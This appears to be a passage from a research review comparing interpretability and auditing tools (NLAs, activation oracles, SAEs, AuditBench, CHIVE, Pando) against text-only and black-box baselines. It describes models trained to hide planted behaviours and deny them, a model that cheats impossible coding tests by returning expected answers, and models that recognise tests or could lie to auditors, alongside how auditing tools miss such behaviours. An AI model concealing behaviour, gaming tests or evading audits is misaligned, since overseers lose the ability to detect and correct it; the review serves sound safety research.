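A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations without being given questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained two models together (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor turns those paragraphs back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², so an NLA resembles an SAE with English text in place of the list of features. The trained NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

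### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first released in September 2025, tested Patchscopes and LIT on six datasets from earlier research on verbalizers. The questions ask for simple facts, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the constellation a star belongs to. The baseline was the same language model with the original text and the question in its prompt. These are the average accuracies:

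| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes did badly even though it produced one answer for every layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any was right. With Llama, LIT beat the baseline significantly on both athlete datasets (0.66 to 0.59 and 0.84 to 0.76), so "neither method outperforms the baseline" holds on average but not on every dataset.

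We can't tell from the tie on these datasets whether LIT used the activations. The target and the baseline were the same model, so the baseline already had all the target's information about currencies, and even a perfect reader of activations would have had nothing to add.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a text from its activations, a method called text inversion. They gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama along with the questions, and its accuracy again averaged 0.64. The activations therefore contained enough of the original text to account for LIT's whole score.

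### Whose knowledge the answers contain

Telling the explanations apart requires a target that has information the verbalizer lacks. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. When the attributes matched what the names suggested, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. That fell to 3% after the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, so LIT had mostly been predicting the country from the names.

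In another version, both the names and the attributes were made up. The researchers varied which model had trained on the biographies, with these average accuracies across the six attributes:

| Who had learned about the people | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The first row comes from a version with more possible answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the second. The last row is the most damaging, because the verbalizers described these people as accurately when the target had never encountered them as when it had. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the second version had at most ten possible answers per attribute. But the verbalizers could only have learned that list of answers from their own training.

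This is strong evidence against these two methods at this model size, but it doesn't settle the matter for activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test with 100 people, using an oracle trained only on the original model's activations. The target's input was only "My name is" followed by a name. On open models, accuracy was about 5% with an untrained verbalizer and about 14% with the oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%.

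The oracle couldn't have found these facts in the text or in its own training, so the result suggests that it gets some information from the target. Part of the rise could still come from better guesses, since an oracle that has learned to answer "What is this person's favourite food?" with a common food will sometimes be right. Running the same oracle on the original model, which wasn't fine-tuned on these facts, would measure the effect of guessing. The oracle also recovers limited information, whereas the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly.

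*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that an oracle beat a text-only baseline at explaining why Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the activations from the last token and 2.10 with those from the last 50. The higher score beat the baseline, which was Qwen3-8B itself answering the same question with the full text.

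That baseline depends on how well Qwen3-8B reads the text, though, and a stronger model might infer more from the same text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found this when they asked for a blogger's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. Under almost all of 32 phrasings, Qwen3-8B was more accurate with an NLA's descriptions of four to eight randomly chosen activations than with the document itself. But when both models were given only the document, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B.

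Comparing Qwen3-8B with itself helps show whether the descriptions contain information that the model has but can't report, although the NLA's verbalizer also had extra training in describing activations. The best available reader is a more useful baseline for deciding whether to use an NLA.

### Reconstruction is weak evidence of truth

The training objective for NLAs also doesn't require the descriptions to be true. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation the text stands for. If a verbalizer wrote "cooking" whenever the target model was processing French, and the reconstructor learned this pattern, the reconstruction could be perfect even though every description was false. This is the main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026).

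An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B suggests the worry is realistic. Before the main training, the verbalizer learns from another model's guesses about what a language model might be thinking as it reads a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used guesses from Claude Opus 4.5. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced such guesses with implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

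Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one kind of private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information is mostly in the meaning of the text, not its exact wording. This doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because translation preserves false statements just as well as true ones. They also found that the descriptions contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which didn't fall with training. Claims were more reliable when they were about the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens.

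Editing a description and observing how the target model responds provides better evidence. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the target's activations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added direction may act like an instruction in the prompt. If so, the result would show that the content of the edit can influence the model, but not that the original description captured a belief.

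Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs recover information that the researchers already knew was there. Scores improved during training, but they acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests. They didn't need a text-only baseline because they used the tests to compare NLAs with each other, but a claim that NLAs reveal more than the text does would require one.

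### Predicting what an edit would change

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues from Anthropic and its Fellows Program ran that comparison on a more practical question, whether the tools help someone predict a model's behaviour. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three of them on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

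Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and finds out what causes it:

1. The target answers each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in various ways, collects 30 new answers for each edit, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
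4. A judge checks how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second. Gemma's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. This kind of mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs a and b, so the names max and min had evidently caused it.

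The correct answers in this test come from the measured effects of the edits, not the agent's explanations. A predictor reads the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is "yes" if the measured change was at least 50 points and "no" if it was at most 15. The team dropped edits in between. With 30 answers with the edit and 30 without it, the standard error of the measured change is at most about 13 points, so an edit with no effect would very rarely count as a "yes". The "no" cases are also hard to recognise at a glance, because the agent had thought each of those edits worth trying.

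One predictor had only the transcript. The others could also make up to five calls to a tool: asking an activation oracle a question about a passage, or getting NLA descriptions or labelled SAE features for up to 32 tokens. These are the AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
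| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the three tools improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's significantly worse. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3-8B. The team had chosen them because all three helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours.

### Whether the predictors used the tools badly

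A tool can look useless because of how people use it or score it. Bauer and colleagues report that one activation oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 at detecting sycophancy, no better than chance, because it answered "No" to nearly everything. Its AUC on the same task was 0.83, so its internal probabilities contained a useful signal.

CHIVE avoids that mistake by using AUC. Karvonen and colleagues tried many ways to get more out of the tools, but none produced an uplift. They varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The change in AUC was always between −0.012 and +0.004, and never statistically distinguishable from zero. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, so it couldn't miss the important ones. They also improved the prompts by hand and ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to optimise the prompts and settings.

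Removing the filters that had limited the test to clear, reproducible causes did not change the result either. With reasoning switched on in Qwen3-8B, the transcript-only predictor reached 0.87, and the tools still added nothing, even on claims the predictor had been unsure about.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With Opus 4.8, each tool reversed between 8% and 16% of the yes-or-no answers, usually to a prediction that the edit wouldn't change the behaviour. The NLA lowered accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and raised it from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. Opus became more likely to predict no change for both kinds of edit but no better at telling them apart, so its AUC hardly changed.

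### Descriptions without causes

The team's main explanation is that the tools describe both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour but rarely connect the two. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA descriptions that Opus requested stated the cause in only three (0.6%). Checking every token in the transcripts raised this to 1.2%.

Weaker clues were much more common. A judge found at least one in 47% of the cases where the edit mattered and in 30% of those where it didn't. These clues alone gave an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same cases. Adding them to the transcript raised the AUC by 0.001, so most of the useful information in them was already in the text, as one would expect if the NLA's descriptions largely repeat the input.

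Some descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers on Twitch, a video site, usually set, and Gemma looked up the goals for a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. When given only the transcript, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else and got the answer right.

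Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the causes are missing from the activations or current tools fail to extract them. Bazzani and Mossing lean towards the first explanation for some questions. They changed the NLA to read several layers and earlier parts of the text, which improved results on most of their tests, but not on the test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

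Another CHIVE experiment supports the same conclusion. The team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, then trained each to predict the other's behaviour using the same data. A model that could draw on its own internal state should predict itself better than an equally trained outsider. Neither model showed this advantage, although earlier research with the same two models had found it in a narrower test with planted hints.

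### Where nobody can sample the answer

The main defence of the tools is that CHIVE tests them where they are least needed, because anyone who can run the target can try the edit and see what happens. In a comment on the study's forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Marks described two situations in which running the model doesn't help. A model might avoid causing harm only because it realises it is in a test, and it is very hard to build a realistic test in which it could, say, kill someone. Or it might knowingly give answers whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice.

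Marks still thought it plausible that the tools would help on CHIVE, and he counts the result as evidence against their usefulness and reliability. That seems right, because if a tool fails to identify simple causes that researchers can check, they need a positive reason to trust it on harder ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer such a reason in the case of test awareness. They took 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any NLA description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned a test. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real programming work, both about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate.

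But they compared the descriptions with what the model had written about being tested, not with what a reader could infer from the transcript. The verbalizer is also a language model, and some of its descriptions name the benchmark, so it may have recognised the test from traces of the text in the activation. The researchers think this is less likely with a single activation than with the whole transcript. They also prefer the NLA to asking the model directly, because a deceptive model could lie.

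Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes about new models. The blog version of *Would This Change Your Answer?* argues that the behaviours in system cards are more sophisticated than most of CHIVE's, and may therefore have clearer internal representations. System cards also often make claims about what a model believed rather than what caused its behaviour, but the post concedes that such claims tend to imply a cause. For example, learning that a model considered a forbidden shortcut legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have avoided it.

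The team also admits that most system-card case studies don't compare the tools with simply reading the transcripts, so it generally can't tell how much evidence the tools added. It recommends treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

Karvonen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for four case studies in the NLA paper, which presents NLAs as a good way to generate hypotheses. They described each odd behaviour without its cause and asked two Claude models trained before the paper came out for five possible explanations. In every case, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

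In one of the four, Claude Opus 4.6 had replied in Russian to an English prompt because of training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the response. Opus 4.5 ranked this cause first in 3 of 10 attempts and in the top three in 6. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. An investigator with a list of guesses also wouldn't know which one to pursue, whereas the NLA's repeated references to Russian had led the researchers to look for the faulty data.

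## Auditing models with planted behaviours: how much each tool adds

Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because each had already helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such tests have a great advantage over tests on natural behaviour because the researchers know the right answer.

Audits of models with planted behaviours work as component ablations of an investigation, where the component is one of the investigator's tools. Researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering its users. Researchers often call these altered models "model organisms", after the flies and mice used in biology laboratories. An investigator, usually another language model acting as an agent, questions the model and guesses what the behaviour is. The researchers run many investigations with and without a tool, and the difference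 in success is the tool's uplift. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also use its internals.

The uplift measured this way depends on how good the investigator was without the tool and on how closely the planted behaviour resembles one a model picks up in ordinary training.

### More prompts or a better technique

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, like flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others depend on the context, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, or unbroken praise for users who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour both by training on conversations that demonstrate it and by training on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, in a weaker and a stronger version, which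 makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its standing instructions, and in most settings it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Ten guesses is generous, but every tool had the same allowance. Each tool got 896 runs, 16 per model. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. It is probably larger because there were only 14 behaviours, so differences of a point or two between tools mean little.

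Three of the black-box tools are unusual ways of sampling from a model. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues plain text with no chat formatting. The agent could use these techniques by hand or in batches. In the batched version, an auxiliary model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the tool returned all the answers.

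| Agent has | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| One of the three techniques, used by hand | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |

Access to the techniques alone added nothing. With generated prompts as well, the same techniques raised success 16 to 22 points above chat alone. The auxiliary model was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the gain didn't come from a more capable model. Some of it may have come from the volume of output, because tool outputs didn't count towards the 25,000 tokens and a single call could return 100 answers.

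The techniques might still matter once someone uses them often enough. AuditBench has no setting in which the auxiliary model writes prompts for ordinary chat, so it can't rule out an interaction between the techniques and the generated prompts. Two results suggest there is one. User sampling with generated prompts found the praise for Anthropic staff in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Text completion did best on the models trained on documents, which are also plain text.

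The tool closest to bulk chat was Petri, an automated auditor that held conversations based on 106 preset scenarios. Agents that could read its 50 most suspicious transcripts succeeded 30.9% of the time, less often than agents with chat alone. But most of the scenarios gave the model a chance to commit sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve, so the result is a poor test of what varied chat prompts could do.

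All these figures come from a second round of experiments. In the first, a fault in the training data made some models continue past the end of their answers and write the user's reply, which is a problem in a test that includes user sampling. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. Chat alone had scored about 37% in the first round, and generated prompts scored highest in both rounds.

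### Where white-box tools helped and hurt

AuditBench included five white-box tools: SAE features, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. The logit lens treats the activations of a middle layer as if they came from the last one, and lists the words they would make most likely.

The tools helped most on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training, the average changed by less than one percentage point. With the stronger concealment training, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 points on the document models and 3.8 on the conversation models.

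Averaged over the four groups, these changes almost cancel out, in large part because steering the model towards honesty cut success to 22.3%. The other four tools averaged about 3 points above chat alone. Activation oracles did best, along with steering the model towards the answers it gives under prefilling. SAEs and the logit lens added little on any group.

SAEs did have one clear success, on a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE it did so in 8, because the list of active features included several about AI governance and the agent followed them up. But activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and two of the generated-prompt tools raised it to 15, so an SAE wasn't necessary to find the behaviour.

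The hardest group was the conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training. On these models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

### Good evidence and wrong guesses

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked the tools without an agent by running each on fixed prompts and having a language model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

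Agents often don't use the tools they are given. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion by hand, the agent never called it. The 35% for the sampling techniques therefore partly reflects agents' failure to try them. Agents with prefilling often used openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agents that use it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of their runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. They found one behaviour, deferring to mistaken users, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. Honesty steering distracted agents by producing confessions to faults the models didn't have.

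Finally, the agent has to turn a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its SAE features included one for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Agents misread black-box evidence too. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook this for sycophancy.

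The third reason suggests that the gap comes partly from how the team measured it. The judge that rated the tools' evidence knew the planted behaviour, but an investigator never does. A feature about programming contests looks much more revealing to someone who already knows that the model cheats at programming. The agent's success is therefore a better measure of how useful a tool is, though only for an agent of about that ability. A more capable agent might have used the same features well.

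*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap with a newer tool, a small set of added parameters trained to make a model describe behaviours it has learned. The adapter produced a correct description at least some of the time on 50 of AuditBench's 56 models, but the agent using it succeeded in 59% of runs. In the paper's comparison, the next best tool reached 53% and the best white-box tool 44%. The adapter's lead may be smaller than this, since text completion with generated prompts scored 58.0% in AuditBench's second round. Training the adapter also required about 600 other models with known behaviours, far more preparation than any of the other tools had.

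### Whether the white-box tools got the same help

AuditBench tuned its white-box tools. For the SAE, it discarded features about syntax and kept only the tokens whose features shared a theme, after trying 11 settings for the theme filter. It also tried 15 settings for the logit lens and 9 strengths for steering. The tuning used 12 models with the weaker concealment training, which may help explain why the tools did relatively well in that half of the benchmark. Those 12 models were also among the 56 in the final results. One of them was the model sceptical of AI regulation, so the SAE's best-known success came on a model used to tune it.

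But the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't choose others. One behaviour appears only when the user works at Anthropic. There is little reason to expect signs of it on a general prompt, and no white-box tool helped to find it. The generated-prompt tools, in contrast, could produce 100 new situations based on a hint from the agent, and this kind of help mattered most for the black-box tools.

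A matched comparison would have run the activation oracle on the answers to those 100 prompts. As it stands, AuditBench is good evidence that varied prompts help, and weaker evidence that reading outputs is better than reading activations. (The steering tools did let the agent write its own prompts, so this objection doesn't excuse their results.)

Other comparisons have given their methods more equal support. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tuned the settings of both its black-box and white-box methods on a separate validation set. Putting more effort into the baseline can also change the result. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared methods for finding behavioural differences between two models. An improved baseline that simply uses a language model did about as well as an SAE-based method.

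### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pando* that many tests of white-box tools don't control for how much can be learned by asking the model why it does something. If good questioning alone can reveal a behaviour, a tool may appear to help because it improves the questioning, not because it reads anything useful inside the model. They call this the elicitation confounder, and built a benchmark in which they could control how much a model's own explanations reveal.

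Each of the 720 models is a copy of Gemma 2 2B that answers yes or no to cases with ten fields. In one of the three scenarios, the question is whether to buy a car, and the fields include its price, colour and condition. The answer follows a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A two-field tree might accept only new cars under $40,000 and used cars under $15,000. A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, which cites only fields that the tree doesn't use. The rest learned to give only the answer.

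The investigator sees ten cases with the model's answers, along with the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 infers a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other cases. Here is the share of those 90 on which the inferred rule agreed with the model:

| Investigator has the ten cases and | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
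| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked better than any white-box tool when its explanation was truthful. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. These methods estimate how much the model's preference for yes over no would change if a field changed slightly, and RelP (relevance patching) refines this idea. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

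Zhong and colleagues traced this difference to what each tool's scores depend on. In the car scenario, whether a field belonged to the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, after controlling for the field and its value. For the logit lens, it explained a further 2%, while 47% of the variation depended on which field it was. The logit lens mostly shows what the case is about, much as the descriptions in the previous section mostly repeated the input.

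The same paper also compares the gradient methods with a stronger baseline, a program that uses no language model and has no access to Gemma's internals. It searches for decision trees consistent with the ten answers and takes a majority vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, so with false explanations it came within 0.2 points of RelP. The program has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree. Still, its scores show that GPT-5.1 could have got more out of the ten examples, and part of RelP's gain may have made up for that. RelP was clearly better at identifying the fields in the rule, with an F1 of 78.4% compared with 68.0% for the vote and 61.6% for the ten cases alone. I take this as the stronger evidence that gradients reveal something about the rule that the examples don't.

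A tool also helps more when examples are scarce. With three cases instead of ten, RelP's lead over having no tool grew to about 10 points wherever explanations were missing or false. An AI research agent tried 78 variants over about 25 hours, but improved on RelP's accuracy by only one or two points and found no new source of information.

### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on uplift. Let Y be the model's answer to a new case X, D the transcript of earlier cases and answers, V the model's stated explanation, and W the tool's output. For an investigator who makes the best possible use of everything available,

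gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I),

where I = I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already give. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin flip contains ln 2 ≈ 0.69 of them.

To prove the bound, suppose the investigator thinks the model will answer yes with probability p before seeing the tool's output and q afterwards. The best guess is correct with probability ½ + |p − ½| before and ½ + |q − ½| after, so accuracy can rise by at most |q − p|. Pinsker's inequality implies that a shift from p to q requires at least 2(q − p)² nats of information. Averaging over cases completes the proof.

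If a tool adds 0.02 nats of information, about 3% of the information in a fair coin flip, it can raise accuracy by at most √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.10, or 10 points. If it adds no information beyond the transcript and the explanation, it can't raise accuracy at all, however impressive its output looks. This expresses the elicitation confounder mathematically, because a full and truthful explanation leaves the tool nothing to add.

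The bound is less useful for interpreting an actual score because it assumes a perfect investigator. A real one can gain from a tool that only points out what was already in the transcript. RelP's 4.7-point gain would require at least 2 × 0.047² ≈ 0.0044 nats of new information if GPT-5.1 were perfect, but the success of the tree vote shows that it isn't. A tool can also add plenty of information without improving accuracy, if it only makes the investigator surer of guesses that were already right.

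### Damage from planting the behaviour

Pando's negative results also depend on the state of its models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of them and found that the training had harmed other abilities. On a conversation benchmark, they scored 86% as high as the original Gemma. The team retrained the same rules into Gemma with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which largely repaired the damage. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models that recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage to the models caused some of the logit lens's failure.

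Wang and colleagues then planted biases in a medical question-answering task, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 models. All three white-box tools they tried helped with the racial bias, but steering lowered the investigator's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale for a bias about age. Black-box questioning tended to work better when the model mentioned the bias more often in its written reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79). This is consistent with the elicitation confounder, in which a tool's uplift varies with how much the model already reveals.

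### A large uplift from comparing two models

The biggest uplift in this kind of test came from a tool that compares a fine-tuned model with its original. In the Activation Difference Lens, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 random passages of web text. At each of the first five tokens, they average the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations:

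δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before).

They translate δ into words with Patchscopes, and add it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how the output changes. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. Patchscopes translated its δ into "cat" and "kitty", and when δ was added while the model answered a request for a joke about a barista, the output included a "cozy cat coffee".

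The team gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. These are the shares of models for which the agent's average grade showed that it had found at least the broad purpose of the training, or much of the detail:

| Agent has | Broad purpose | Much of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat with both models, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

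The baseline was reasonably well equipped. It could send every prompt to both models, had ten times as many prompts as the agent with the lens, and saw ordinary answers to the 20 prompts used for steering. But it had to write its own prompts, and AuditBench suggests that having an auxiliary model write hundreds of them would have narrowed the gap.

The lens also combines reading the models' internals with comparing the two models. *Diff Mining* (2026) amounts to a substitution test of reading the internals, because it compares only the models' output scores for each possible next token, again on unrelated text. It identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly better than leading model-comparison methods, many of which need the models' internals. An agent given its list of words also did better. Much of the lens's uplift may therefore come from comparison with the original model,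 which an auditor can do without reading activations.

### Traces that real training may not leave

Minder and colleagues warn that their success may depend on overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its error by leaning towards that subject even on unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the original model's values. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, while predictions of ordinary web text got better in two of three models, as expected if δ is a form of overfitting. The broad fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

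So the lens may be good at finding planted behaviours because of how people plant them. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data greatly reduced the traces, and with equal amounts the agents no longer did well. The added text also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in one model, so some of those models may have been harder to read because there was less to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed that ambiguity. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training until all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. The quirk was still far easier to find in some models than in others, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to the next. Diluting the training data with an equal amount of unrelated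 text was not a reliable remedy. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about the same in four.

Blending the quirk into the model's original training data tended to produce less readable models, as did training a new model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk. The second method lowered the oracles' average accuracy from 41.1% to 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. But they held the strength of the behaviour nearly constant, and the same tool still looked good or poor depending on the method used to plant the behaviour.

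## Building a fair control: what to match and what to vary

In each of the eight cases, researchers replaced the featured component with something simpler or removed it, and kept the rest of the pipeline as similar as they could. How much each comparison can show depends largely on which other differences remained.

| Component on trial | What replaced it | What stayed equal | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
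| HRM's two-speed hierarchy | A plain transformer | Parameters, outer loop, data, voting | Computation per pass; nobody tuned the transformer |
| Coconut's fed-back hidden states | A learned pause token | Training schedule, number of slots | Batch size, in one repeat |
| Rewards for correct answers | Coin-flip rewards | Model, questions, algorithm, number of updates | Nothing by design, but results varied with the seed |
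| Evolutionary search | Two simple ways of sampling programs | Prompt, $20 of model use | Mix of models; partial edits or whole programs |
| SAE features for detection | A linear probe on raw activations | Model, layer, labelled examples | SAE features had helped to clean the data |
| SAE features for steering | A difference-in-means direction | Model, layer, instructions, tuning of strength | Labelled texts for one, ready-made feature labels for the other |
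| Descriptions of activations | The transcript alone | Predictor, transcript, question | Extra tool calls and text for predictors with a tool |
| White-box auditing tools | Chat, or black-box tools with generated prompts | Investigator, audited models, writing limit | Variety of prompts each tool covered |

Six factors matter in many of these comparisons: compute, number of samples, model size, prompts, tuning effort and supervision. Matching one doesn't ensure that the others match. For example, ARC Prize's transformer matched HRM in parameters but not in compute. Treating methods identically can also be unfair. ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt made both sampling baselines worse, so it would have been fairer to spend equal effort on each method's prompt than to use the same text for all of them.

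What to match also depends on the claim. Compute doesn't need to be matched to show only that a new system is more accurate, but anyone who credits the higher accuracy to one component has to rule out extra compute as the cause.

### Three mismatches in research on self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found unequal supervision, prompts and numbers of samples in research on self-correction, in which a language model reviews and revises its own answers.

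Two published methods used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide without the correct answer, its score fell to 75.1% after one round of revision and 74.7% after two.

A third self-correction method had raised the score on a constrained-writing task from 44.0 to 67.0, but its feedback contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 with a single call. Self-correction, which took seven calls, then lowered the score to 75.1.

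The unequal number of samples affected multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A debate produces many answers, and a majority vote over many independent answers already beats a single one. Huang and colleagues ran debates among three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8k test problems and compared them with votes:

| Answers per problem | Debate | Majority vote |
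|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 76.7% (no vote) |
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% (one round) | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% (two rounds) | 88.2% |

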